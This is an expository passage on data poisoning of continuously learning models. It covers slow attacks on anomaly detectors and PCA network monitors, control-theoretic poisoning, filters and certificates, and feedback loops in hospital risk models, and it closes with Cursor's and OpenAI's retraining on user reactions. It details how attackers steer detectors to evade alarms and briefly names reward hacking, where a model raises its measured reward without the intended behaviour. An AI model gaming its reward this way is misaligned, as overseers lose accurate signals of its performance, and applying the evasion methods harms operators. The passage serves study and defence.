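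Kloft and Laskov tried to avoid this trade-off with a detector that keeps its stored points varied by replacing the one most similar to each new point. In simulations, the attacker still made progress at a steady rate. When requests had many features, the attack was faster than it was against the simple fixed-weight rule.

The difference between 19,000 and 3,000 matters less for the attacks tested. The experiments measured how far 20 kinds of exploit against web software lay outside the boundary of a detector trained on real web requests. The distances ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 *r*, where the two rules in the table hardly differ. When the detector held 250 points and discarded the one most similar to each new point, the attacker had to replace at most 35 per cent of the points, or fewer than 90 requests.

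Honest traffic offers better protection. Suppose the attacker supplies only a share *ν* of the new points and has already moved the mean by *D* × *r*. Each attack point pushes the mean on by *r*/*n*, and each honest point pulls it back by *D* × *r*/*n* on average. The two forces balance when

*ν* = (1 − *ν*) × *D*, or *D* = *ν* / (1 − *ν*)

The expected shift never exceeds this limit, however long the attack lasts. A shift of 3*r* requires the attacker to send 75 per cent of all traffic. The 20 exploits required between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent. In a simulated attack with the exploit that needed 15.2 per cent, the attacker succeeded with 16 per cent of the traffic and failed with 14 per cent. To reach 15 per cent, an attacker must send about 176,000 requests a day to a site with a million honest daily requests, but only 176 to a site with a thousand, so the limit gives quiet sites little protection.

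The limit depends on the detector continuing to accept legitimate points. As the boundary moves away from normal traffic, some legitimate requests fall outside it, raise false alarms and no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose that the operator switch off learning and restore a safe state when the false alarm rate passes a set threshold, 0.5 per cent in their experiment. The operator can estimate the false alarm rate by holding new data back for a day or so before training on it, but this delay loses some of the speed that led the operator to choose continuous learning.

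### Three weeks of extra traffic on a backbone network

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), a group at Berkeley and Intel, studied slow poisoning in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, using recorded traffic from Abilene, an American research network. They attacked a detector that monitors many network links at once. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. One pattern might be that traffic rises on every link in the morning. The detector learned four patterns from a week of traffic and raised an alarm when too much of the later traffic did not fit them.

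An attacker plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, along one route through the network. During the week before, the attacker adds useless traffic to that route in widely varying amounts. When the detector retrains, it treats large swings on the route as normal, and the flood then fits that pattern.

On clean data the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. Adding an average of 4 per cent extra traffic to the links along the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent. When the attacker increased the traffic by 5 per cent a week for three weeks, the chance of evading the detector reached 50 per cent. Because the detector was retrained each week on the previous week's poisoned traffic, the attacker did not need a large increase in any single week.

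Three weekly increases of 5 per cent compound to about 16 per cent, which is more than the 10 per cent of the one-week attack, so these figures alone do not show that the slower attack takes less effort. An operator might attribute a weekly rise of 5 per cent to a growing number of users. As with gradual changes in click data, comparing each week with a fixed earlier week would reveal the total increase.

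Letting the detector learn more than four patterns did not help. The group planned to try versions of PCA that are less sensitive to extreme values. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presented a defence for this type of detector.

### What the attacker wants, and when

Theoretical work on poisoned data streams depends on which of the model's many versions the attacker cares about. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, distinguish two cases. In a semi-online attack only the last version matters, for instance because a company trains on a stream and then releases a frozen model. In a fully online attack every version matters, because each one serves users for a while. If *f*(*w*) measures the harm that weights *w* cause and *w*ₜ are the weights after *t* updates, the attacker's aims are

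semi-online: make *f*(*w*_T) as large as possible, where *T* is the last update

fully online: make *f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + … + *f*(*w*_T) as large as possible

A spammer who wants the filter to fail every day mounts a fully online attack. The Abilene attacker needs the detector to fail only on the day of the flood, so that attack is better described as semi-online, even though the detector keeps learning afterwards.

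Wang and Chaudhuri assumed an attacker who knows the full stream and can alter a limited number of records. Attacks that used the order of the records did far more damage than attacks that ignored it. The semi-online attacker had the easier task. Wang and Chaudhuri also found that learners whose steps shrink quickly over time were more vulnerable. This at first seems to contradict Kloft and Laskov, whose detector becomes harder to move as its steps shrink.

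Timing is the likely explanation. Kloft and Laskov's attacker arrives after *n* honest points have stabilised the mean. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker can alter the first records in the stream, when update steps are large, and later honest records have too little effect to undo the damage. Forgetting therefore also helps the defender. If an attacker shifts a fixed-weight detector slightly and then stops, about 3,000 honest points remove 95 per cent of the shift. After a shift of 3*r*, the detector does not recover, because all the old normal traffic lies at least 2*r* from the mean, so the detector rejects it and never trains on it.

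### Poisoning as steering

Full knowledge of the future is unrealistic, and Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, drop that assumption. They treat the attack as a control problem, like keeping a vehicle on course in changing wind. Before each update the attacker sees the current model and the next honest record, and may change the record. Each step has a cost:

cost = *λ* × (how far the model is from what the attacker wants) + (how much the attacker changed the record)

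The number *λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives the result relative to the effort or the risk of discovery. The attacker tries to keep the total cost low over the whole campaign, with later costs counting for less.

The attacker doesn't know which records will come next, so it assumes they will resemble those seen so far. It plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, looks at the updated model and plans again. Car and aircraft engineers use the same method, called model predictive control. Zhang and colleagues proved that the attacker's loss from not knowing the true data distribution is at most proportional to the error in its estimate of that distribution. For records drawn from a finite set, quadrupling the number of observations roughly halves this upper bound. In their experiments, such attackers came close to the best possible result.

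The unpredictability of future data gives an operator little lasting protection. It matters more whether the attacker can see the model after each update, as Zhang and colleagues assume. An outsider usually sees only some of the model's outputs. But Kloft and Laskov point out that someone who can watch the same network traffic as a detector can train a close copy of the detector, and they advise designers to assume that attackers know the model.

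### Which filters hold

Most operators filter incoming records before training on them. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, worked out when four common filters can stop a semi-online attacker. They studied logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. Each training record pushes the weights in a direction set by its features and label. However many records the attacker poisons, the model can reach the attacker's target only if the records that pass the filter, alone or in combination, push the weights towards it.

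| Filter | Which records pass | Effect on a semi-online attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Those whose features are not too large overall | Always allows fast poisoning |
| Independent labelling | Any of limited size, with a label from an annotator the attacker does not control | Can block the attack or allow fast poisoning, depending on which records the annotator's labels make possible |
| Distance from the class average | Those close to the average of their own class | Blocks the attack if the limit is tight enough and allows fast poisoning if it is loose |
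| Slab | Those close to their class average along the line that joins the two class averages | Can also block or allow the attack, but may be highly effective overall |

Fast poisoning here means that each halving of the remaining distance to the target model takes about the same number of records. Independent labelling can fail to protect a model. In the SpamBayes attack, which targeted a different kind of model, the organisation labelled every attack message correctly, but the attack still damaged its filter.

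The last two filters in the table need class averages, and Wang and colleagues assume that the operator computes these from clean starting data that the attacker cannot alter. The developer of a frozen model can reasonably prepare such a set once. With continuous learning, the set becomes outdated, like the bank's test payments, and the filter begins to reject honest records. If the operator refreshes the averages from incoming data, the attacker can move them with the method Kloft and Laskov analysed. A trusted new sample avoids both problems, but people have to collect and check it.

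Wang and colleagues also tested a weaker, fully online attacker who knows only past data and can add records only at certain positions. The filters worked well against this attacker when the two classes were far apart and had few features, but less well when the classes were close together and had many. Spam that imitates ordinary business mail is an example of the harder case.

### Accuracy that stays perfect until it collapses

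Monitoring accuracy seems an obvious way to notice an attack in progress. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, found a case where it gives almost no warning. They used a standard theoretical arrangement in which one model, the teacher, supplies the correct labels and another, the student, learns from them. An attacker sits between the two and mixes in labels from a third model, the target:

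altered label = (1 − *a*) × correct label + *a* × target label

The attacker chooses *a* and pays a price *C* for large changes. For a simple linear student that trains on very large batches, the best attack brings the student to rest at a point between the teacher and the target. Its distance from the teacher, as a share of the whole way, is

*d* = 1 / (1 + *C*)

At *C* = 3 the student ends up a quarter of the way to the target, and at *C* = 0 it reaches it.

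If the attacker wants every yes-or-no answer reversed, the target's weights are the teacher's weights with the opposite sign, and the student's weights settle at (1 − 2*d*) times the teacher's. Only the sign of the output decides the answer, so at *d* = 0.49 every answer is still correct, even though the student's weights have shrunk to 2 per cent of their proper size. At *d* = 0.51 every answer is wrong. Accuracy drops from 100 per cent to zero as *C* falls below 1.

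An accuracy monitor would show no change until then. By the formula, the average size of the scores would shrink from the start, so tracking it could provide an extra check that takes little computation. In Margiotta and colleagues' experiments, a small classifier for handwritten ones and sevens abruptly lost its accuracy close to the predicted point, and larger image networks behaved broadly similarly.

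They also found that small batches help the attacker. For an attacker who plans only one step ahead, a student that trains on *P* records at a time settles on average at

*d* = 1 / (1 + *C* × *P*/(*P* + 2))

With *C* = 1, this gives 0.75 for single records, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large batches. Small batches differ from one another much more than large ones do, so the attacker can save the strongest changes for the batches that will move the student most. An operator who updates after every record loses the protection of large batches and the time for review.

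This attacker is stronger than most real attackers, because altering labels throughout the stream requires access to the pipeline or control of most of the people who supply feedback. Margiotta and colleagues also studied attacks that alter only a fraction of the labels in each batch.

### Certificates against attackers who adapt

A robustness certificate is a calculated upper limit on the damage that any attacker can do under stated conditions. Kloft and Laskov's limit of *ν*/(1 − *ν*) works like one for a single type of detector. *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a post by researchers at the software company ServiceNow about their AISTATS 2025 paper, describes a more general method. Its certificates cover attackers who watch the model learn and adjust their data as they go, whereas earlier certificates mostly covered attackers who poison a fixed dataset before training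 begins.

The method treats learning as a chain in which each version of the model depends on the previous version and the next record. It assumes that every record has the same fixed probability of being poisoned. From that probability and the update rule, the software calculates how bad the model could become in the long run. The researchers then tune the learning algorithm to balance performance on clean data against limiting the worst case. They tune it on several data distributions, hoping the result will also suit new ones.

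ServiceNow demonstrated this on estimating a mean, which Kloft and Laskov's detector also does. The researchers tuned the defence on 10 bell-shaped distributions and tested it on a set of 50. The defence made the estimates more accurate across different learning rates and shares of poisoned data. ServiceNow says the method also extends to fraud detectors and to the reward models that score chatbots' answers during training, but its post gives detailed results only for means.

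A certificate holds only if the actual share of poisoned records is no higher than the share it assumes. In the fraud example, the bank cannot count the gang's hundred undisputed payments because they look like honest ones. The bank could assume a high share to be safe, but then the guaranteed limit becomes looser and the tuned model learns more slowly from honest customers. The certificate also covers only the distributions the researchers planned for, and operators use continuous learning because they expect the distribution to change.

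### Federated learning and test-time adaptation

In federated learning, many phones or hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send only their weight changes to a central server, which averages them. Margiotta and colleagues mention the risk that malicious participants have private access to part of the training data. The server cannot check records it never receives, and a malicious participant can send a false weight change without poisoning any records. If the server averages 100 changes, a participant who multiplies its own by 100 moves the shared model by the full amount it wants. The server can cap the size of each change, so that one participant contributes at most a hundredth of the cap per round. Over 1,000 rounds, these contributions can still add up to ten times the cap unless honest participants pull the model back. This is the same straight-line growth as in the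 fixed-weight detector. Taking the median of the changes instead of the mean reduces the effect of extreme values, but it may also reduce the influence of an honest hospital with unusual patients. Some systems encrypt the changes so that the server sees only their sum, which protects participants' privacy but prevents the server from inspecting any single change.

In test-time adaptation, a model updates itself on the unlabelled inputs it is about to answer, with no check between the input and the update. This can help a camera system cope with fog, for example. Some image models adapt by recalculating the average of each internal feature from the current batch and subtracting it. Suppose a batch holds ten images, nine of them have a feature value near 0, and an attacker submits the tenth with a value of 50. The average becomes about 5, so the model subtracts about 5 from the other nine values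 and may misclassify those images, even though the attacker never altered them. Without labels, the operator can't measure accuracy before the change takes effect. The remaining defences are to limit how far one batch can move the model, mix the new averages with stored ones from a tested checkpoint, or reset the model after every batch. Resetting keeps an attacker from building up a change over many batches, but it doesn't protect the nine images that shared a batch with the attacker's.

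## A hospital risk model that changes the data it later learns from

A hospital's risk model can corrupt its own training data even without an attacker. Such models use vital signs and blood tests to estimate which patients are about to get much worse. If doctors and nurses respond well to the alerts, they prevent some of the predicted emergencies. The hospital then records that a patient with alarming test results came to no harm. Unlike the switched clicks in the umbrella example, this record is true, so checking the data won't reveal a fault in it.

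### How a successful alert becomes a misleading label

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through a ward and the model flags 100 of them. Without extra treatment, 80 of the 100 would deteriorate. The staff treat all 100 and prevent 60 of those cases, so only 20 deteriorate. Another 20 deteriorate among the 900 patients the model did not flag.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | In the hospital's records |
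|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Precision (share of alerts that were right) | 80% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged) | 80% | 50% |

If the hospital retrains on these records, the model learns that patients with this pattern have a 20 per cent risk. That figure is correct only while staff keep treating them, and staff treated them because of the alert. If the new model only flags patients above 50 per cent, it won't flag these patients, nobody will give them the extra treatment, and 80 of the next 100 will deteriorate. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* describes the general problem, in which an existing score drives interventions and a replacement trained on the resulting data gives miscalibrated risks.

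Retraining on the untreated patients would bring the estimate back to 80 per cent, and the cycle would start again. Keeping old records in the training set makes the estimate change more slowly. A hundred original records with 80 events and a hundred new ones with 20 give an estimate of 50 per cent, and adding another such batch of treated patients lowers it to 40.

### How fast simulated models got worse

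A hospital cannot observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, so researchers have mostly studied this loop by simulation. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used records of 130,000 patients from two American hospital systems. They divided each dataset into ten periods of equal length and trained a model on one period. They then simulated its use in the next period by changing the recorded outcomes of some patients it had correctly flagged. At the end of each period, they retrained the model on data that included the changed outcomes.

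The researchers varied the effective intervention rate, the share of correct alerts that led staff to act and prevent the outcome. In the ward example this is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent, the highest rate they simulated. Even at 5 per cent, their lowest rate above zero, a single retraining cut the AUC of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from 0.82 to 0.74. With sensitivity held at 90 per cent, the model's specificity, the share of survivors it leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so it would wrongly flag 730 of every 1,000 survivors instead of 560. Performance roughly levelled off after two or three retrainings.

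Vaid and colleagues conclude that the loss is directly proportional to how much staff use the model and how useful it is, but their averages over all retrainings do not fit that well. Specificity was 0.60 with no interventions, 0.48 at an intervention rate of 5 per cent and 0.41 at 50 per cent, so most of the fall had already happened at 5 per cent. Part of that early fall may come from neglect, which the simulation also included. To represent staff who pay less attention to patients without an alert, it turned 1 per cent of correctly unflagged survivors into deaths, whatever the intervention rate. If one patient in ten dies, an intervention rate of 5 per cent prevents four or five deaths per 1,000 patients, and neglect adds about four.

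A model can also spoil the training data for later models. In a second simulation, interventions prompted by a model that predicted acute kidney injury prevented some injuries and some of the deaths that would have followed. Of 1,074 deaths in the original training data for a new mortality model, 404 followed a kidney injury. At an intervention rate of 50 per cent, 185 of those 404 patients were recorded as survivors instead, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

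### False alarms that come true

A model's wrong prediction can also bring about the outcome it predicted. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, considered a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. If doctors believe the prediction, they may switch the patient to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure. The patient then dies, and the recorded label matches the prediction.

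The simulation used 31,269 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, covering 1996 to 2019, in which about a tenth of patients died. In the worst case, where doctors always trust the model, every false alarm becomes a recorded death. If 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die and the model wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other 900, the hospital records 280 deaths instead of 100. Every flagged patient dies, so the model's recorded precision is 100 per cent despite its 180 false alarms. Prevented emergencies have the opposite effect, making a good model look bad.

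Models updated every year did much better than a model frozen after 1997 when there was no feedback loop, but worse when there was one. In a separate test with repeated updates, the false positive rate kept climbing while the AUC stayed stable, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem. AUC only measures how well a model ranks patients, and the ranking hardly changed as more of them crossed the alert threshold.

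Updating the model on only the newest records raised the false positive rate fastest, and retraining it on all records, including the original ones, raised the rate least. Refitting it on only the past year's records was among the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital had recommended this as the quickest way to adapt to a new record system.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) later tested different update frequencies in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. More frequent updates made no significant difference when the training set kept all its old records, but did clearly more damage when old records were discarded. They also point out that a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions that clinicians never see, cannot reveal the loop. Uber's pre-release shadow tests cannot reveal such a loop either, because nobody acts on the predictions.

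### Which remedies helped

In both of Adam and colleagues' studies, the most effective remedy in the hospital data was to drop every patient the model had flagged from the new training data. Methods that tried to pick out only the mislabelled records did poorly, and on a credit-risk dataset none beat random guessing. Using simpler models or choosing an alert threshold with fewer false positives slowed the decline. Vaid and colleagues, who simulated prevented outcomes, got better results from a more complex model, so advice on model complexity may not apply to both feedback loops.

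Vaid and colleagues also tried dropping treated patients and, separately, adding a variable that recorded whether staff had acted on a prediction. When they retrained a deployed model, these remedies mostly restored a summary measure of precision but not the lost specificity. Models with the added variable also relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients.

The ward example helps to explain why deleting records works only partly. The correct risk for the flagged group is 80 per cent.

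| Flagged patients kept for retraining | Records | Events | Risk the model learns from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| None | 0 | 0 | Nothing new |
| All except the 60 whom treatment saved | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Only those who deteriorated | 20 | 20 | 100% |

Even if a hospital knew exactly which patients it had saved, it would have to relabel them rather than delete them. Deleting them would give the wrong answer because the alerts for those patients were correct. Dropping all flagged patients keeps the model from training on their misleading outcomes, but it then learns about high-risk patients only from old records and from the cases it missed.

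### What working hospitals have measured

There is little evidence from working hospitals, and the most direct study relies on simulation for the retraining. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examines CHARTwatch, which has predicted patient deterioration on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveyed clinicians in real time and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and those who agreed were more likely to act.

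The researchers then modelled retraining under a range of assumptions. An effective intervention rate of about 10 per cent came closest to what they had observed. They estimate that the loop would lower CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2 per cent at any one retraining, but that the losses would add up. If each retraining lowered the AUC by one percentage point, ten of them would reduce it from 0.85 to 0.75.

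This is much milder than the drop of almost 10 per cent that Vaid and colleagues found at half the intervention rate. The two studies used different patients and models, and the Toronto poster does not mention simulated neglect. Its estimate of the intervention rate comes from one hospital and at most 100 alerts, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

The poster also tested cleaning the data by removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome. Colacci and colleagues say this may help. The method corresponds to the last row of the table above. It removes false alarms along with the patients whom treatment saved, so it could teach a model to overestimate risk.

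The CAN score estimates American veterans' risk of hospitalisation or death. A researcher told HMP Global Learning Network, a trade outlet, that the score's precision in actual use fell by 4 per cent over five years, which meant about 18,000 additional false positives by 2021. Among high-risk veterans who received palliative care, the false positive rate rose from 61 to 69 per cent. The researcher described this as the ordinary ageing of an algorithm. But better care for flagged veterans would also lower the recorded precision, and these figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

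Many hospitals don't publish how their models perform after deployment. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that 66 per cent of post-implementation studies did not report how the model performed in real use. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, another review, found that only two of 20 studies evaluated a tool after deployment.

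Retraining can also help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients the hospital will admit. Over six years of data, retraining twice a year raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every quarter did no better. Such predictions help a hospital plan its beds, and staff have little reason to prevent an admission that was correctly predicted. Retraining is most dangerous when an alert is meant to help prevent the outcome it predicts.

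### Checking every day without constant false alarms

A hospital that fears its model is getting worse will want to check it often. Suppose for now that the hospital can find out, for every alert, whether the patient would have deteriorated without treatment. It runs a standard significance test at the 5 per cent level each day on that day's patients. Even if nothing has changed, each test has a one-in-twenty chance of raising an alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

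1 − 0.95³⁶⁵ > 99.99%

and the hospital should expect about 18. Testing all the data collected so far is less bad, because today's data overlap heavily with yesterday's. But the chance of a false alarm still reaches about 37 per cent after 100 looks, and it keeps growing.

The hospital could divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which leaves about 0.014 per cent for each daily test over a year. But it would then have to fix the number of tests in advance, and nobody knows how long a model will stay in use.

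Sequential tests remain valid however often anyone looks. Many of them work like a bet against the claim that the model is still good. Suppose the model's normal share of false alerts is 20 per cent. The hospital opens an imaginary account with 1 euro, doubles it after every false alert and multiplies it by 0.75 after every correct one. If the share is still 20 per cent, the account is expected to stay level:

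0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

By Ville's inequality, a player in a fair game has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever multiplying the starting money by twenty. So if the hospital raises an alarm when the account reaches 20 euros, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent over the model's whole life. This limit still holds after retraining, provided that each version's chance of a false alert stays at or below 20 per cent.

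The price is slower detection. The table gives the approximate number of alerts before an alarm, calculated from the average course of each test.

| New share of false alerts | 5% test that ignores repeated looks | Bet designed for a rise to 40% | Bet designed for a rise to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11 | 29 | 37 |
| 30% | 43 | 456 | 106 |

A bet designed for a large decline can take a very long time to detect a small one, so practical versions adjust the size of the bet as results come in.

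A long period of good performance also delays detection, because the account shrinks while the model performs well. After 100 alerts at the normal error rate, it typically holds about a hundredth of a cent. If the share of false alerts then doubled, the test would need about 116 alerts to detect the change instead of 29. The hospital can reset the account to 1 euro whenever it falls below that, but this replaces the lifetime guarantee with a minimum average time between false alarms. With an alarm level of 1,000 euros, false alarms come at least 1,000 alerts apart on average, and the test detects a doubling after about 66 alerts.

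Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, developed sequential tests to detect when a deployed model's error rate has risen. Their method calculates one range for the model's error rate in use and another for its error rate before release, each valid at all times at once. The method raises an alarm only when the bottom of the current range exceeds the top of the earlier range by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. This lets the operator ignore changes in the patients that do not make predictions worse. The method assumes independent observations and requires correct answers for at least some patients, though these may arrive late.

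Conformal test martingales can work without labels. For each new patient, the software measures how unusual the case is and ranks it among all earlier patients. If nothing has changed, the new patient is equally likely to land at any rank, and the test gathers evidence against that. The test assumes that, without a change, the order in which patients arrive carries no information. A normal flu season breaks this assumption, so the test may raise an alarm about a harmless change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives earlier cases different weights so that the test can adapt to mild changes in the patients and still react to a change in the relation between patients' features and outcomes.

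### When treatment hides which alerts were right

Hospitals don't know which flagged patients would have deteriorated without treatment. If the ward used its recorded outcomes, the share of false alerts would seem to jump from 20 to 80 per cent when staff began to act on the model. The betting test would then reject a good model after about six alerts. The test's guarantee limits false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by treatment changing the recorded outcomes.

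The ward also cannot tell from those records whether its model is accurate. If a model was right about only 20 of its 100 flagged patients and the treatment did nothing, the records would still contain 20 events. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) note that researchers agree much less on what to monitor in this situation than on how to validate a model initially.

One option is to withhold the score from some patients at random and compare predictions with outcomes in that group. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, accept that this gives accurate estimates but regard it as ethically troubling once the model is part of normal care. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 alerts a year like those in the ward example and withholds 50. If staff do not notice the danger themselves, 40 of those patients deteriorate, and treatment would have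 saved 30 of them. The hospital learns the model's precision to within about 11 percentage points. With 50 usable results a year, the betting test would take about seven months to detect a doubling of false alerts, and about two years to detect a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, even with a bet designed to detect that rise.

Clinicians might also learn from the alerts and treat the control patients differently, which would bias the comparison. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* looked for this in patients with acute kidney injury. The alerts' effect did not weaken significantly as hospitals used them longer or as clinicians saw more of them.

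The same trial shows why a control group is useful. Before the trial, 16.8 per cent of comparable patients had one of the bad outcomes it tracked. In the control group, which received usual care during the COVID pandemic, the figure was 26.8 per cent. A hospital that introduced a model at that time and compared its results with earlier years could have blamed the model for worse outcomes that were due to sicker patients.

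Causal adjustment tries to get the missing information without withholding anything. Ansari and colleagues estimate how many bad outcomes the model has prevented and add them back:

true precision = recorded precision + (share of all patients saved by the model) / (share of all patients flagged)

In the ward example, the model flagged 100 of 1,000 patients and led staff to save 60 of those flagged, so its true precision is 0.20 + 0.06/0.10 = 0.80. The hospital can count everything in the formula except the 60 saved patients, which it has to estimate from the effect of the treatment and from how many more patients have received it since the model arrived. If the hospital wrongly believes that treatment saves 40 of every 100 flagged patients, it calculates a precision of 0.60.

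Estimating that effect is difficult because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, so treated patients may do worse than untreated ones even if the treatment works. Analysts must account for every factor that influences both the decision to treat and the outcome, and no test on the data can confirm that they have. In simulations of four scenarios, the corrected estimates closely followed the true values. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, uncorrected estimates were off by about 40 per cent for sensitivity and about 65 per cent for precision. The method was not yet tested on a real ward in this work. It also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, which excludes a system that scores the same patient every hour.

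The share of unflagged patients who stay well needs no correction if the model affects care only through its alerts. In the ward example, 880 of the 900 unflagged patients stayed well, and treating the flagged patients does not change that number. A hospital can therefore watch directly for a rise in missed cases. This measure becomes unreliable if staff pay less attention to patients without alerts, as in the neglect that Vaid and colleagues simulated.

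Hospitals can also ask clinicians to judge a sample of alerts, as Colacci and colleagues did. This withholds nothing from patients, but it takes up staff time and relies on clinicians' opinions instead of patient outcomes. At half an hour per case, 100 reviews take 50 hours. If the precision is 80 per cent, that sample estimates it to within about eight percentage points, even if every judgement is correct. Clinicians who have seen the score may also be biased towards it, so Adam and colleagues (2022) propose recording their opinion both before and immediately after the score appears. They consider this feasible only for a random fraction of patients, because it interrupts work on the ward.

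Withholding, adjustment and review all become easier if the hospital knows which alerts staff acted on. Vaid and colleagues recommend that the software record whether staff acted on each prediction. They warn that without accurate records, data from every patient with a positive prediction may become unusable for training. Their proposal also has a drawback, because hospitals that cannot yet keep such records would have to stop using the model until they can.

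## Cursor's Composer and OpenAI's GPT-4o: models retrained on users' reactions

Hospitals often don't know which alerts their staff acted on, but a code editor automatically records whether a programmer used its suggestion. Cursor has used such records to retrain two language models several times a day. OpenAI trained an update of its GPT-4o model partly on users' ratings, but tested and released it as a single new version. Both companies found that training can raise a model's measured reward without producing the behavior the reward was meant to encourage, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

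### How Tab learns when to suggest

Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

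GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant, used a separate filter for this. A programmer who examined it in 2022 found a small model that scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to make the decision, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes those with a high reward more likely. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

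0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The average reward is above zero only when *p* is above 25 per cent, so a model that maximises its reward shows no suggestion when *p* is lower. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of being accepted, and −0.15 for one with a 10 per cent chance. For a threshold of 15 per cent, Cursor could have used rewards of 0.85 and −0.15. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

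In its simplest form, the weight update after each action is

new weights = old weights + *η* × reward × ∇log *π*(action; code)

where *π* is the probability that the current model chooses that action for that code, ∇log *π* is the direction in which the logarithm of this probability grows fastest, and *η* is the step size, as before. The update makes an accepted suggestion more likely and a rejected one less likely.

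The formula only works for actions chosen by the model being trained. After one update, the old records describe the previous model's choices, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to collect more data. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. A longer release gate would therefore slow down training. In principle, only the users who supply the training data need the newest checkpoint. Cursor could give it to a tenth of its users and keep the rest on a version that people had tested for a week, but each step would take longer or use less data.

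The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Assuming the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the training mainly reduced interruptions from unwanted suggestions. For example, if users had accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

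Acceptance is only a rough measure of quality. A programmer may accept a suggestion that is nearly right because correcting it is quicker than typing the code. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which presents an open-source version of Cursor's loop, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, so a programmer who studies a good suggestion for eleven seconds would train the model not to make it. *Windsurf Tab v2*, a post by Cognition, which makes a rival editor, dismisses "accept rate proxy games", but its title advertises 25 to 75 per cent more accepted code.

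Showing nothing also produces no new information, and with a reward of 0, the simple formula leaves the weights unchanged. If the model has wrongly learned not to make suggestions for a certain software library, it rarely gets evidence that users would now accept them. Random variation in its choices still produces a few suggestions, but the rarer they are, the longer the correction takes.

### A new Composer checkpoint every five hours

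Composer takes on larger jobs than Tab. It reads and edits files, runs commands and searches code, and a long task can involve hundreds of these steps. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that Cursor also trains on real sessions because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers, which engineers can copy quite accurately.

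Cursor begins each cycle by collecting billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Its software converts the users' reactions into rewards, and the training adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor releases the new checkpoint only if its results on several test suites haven't declined significantly. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five checkpoints a day. Users get them through Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

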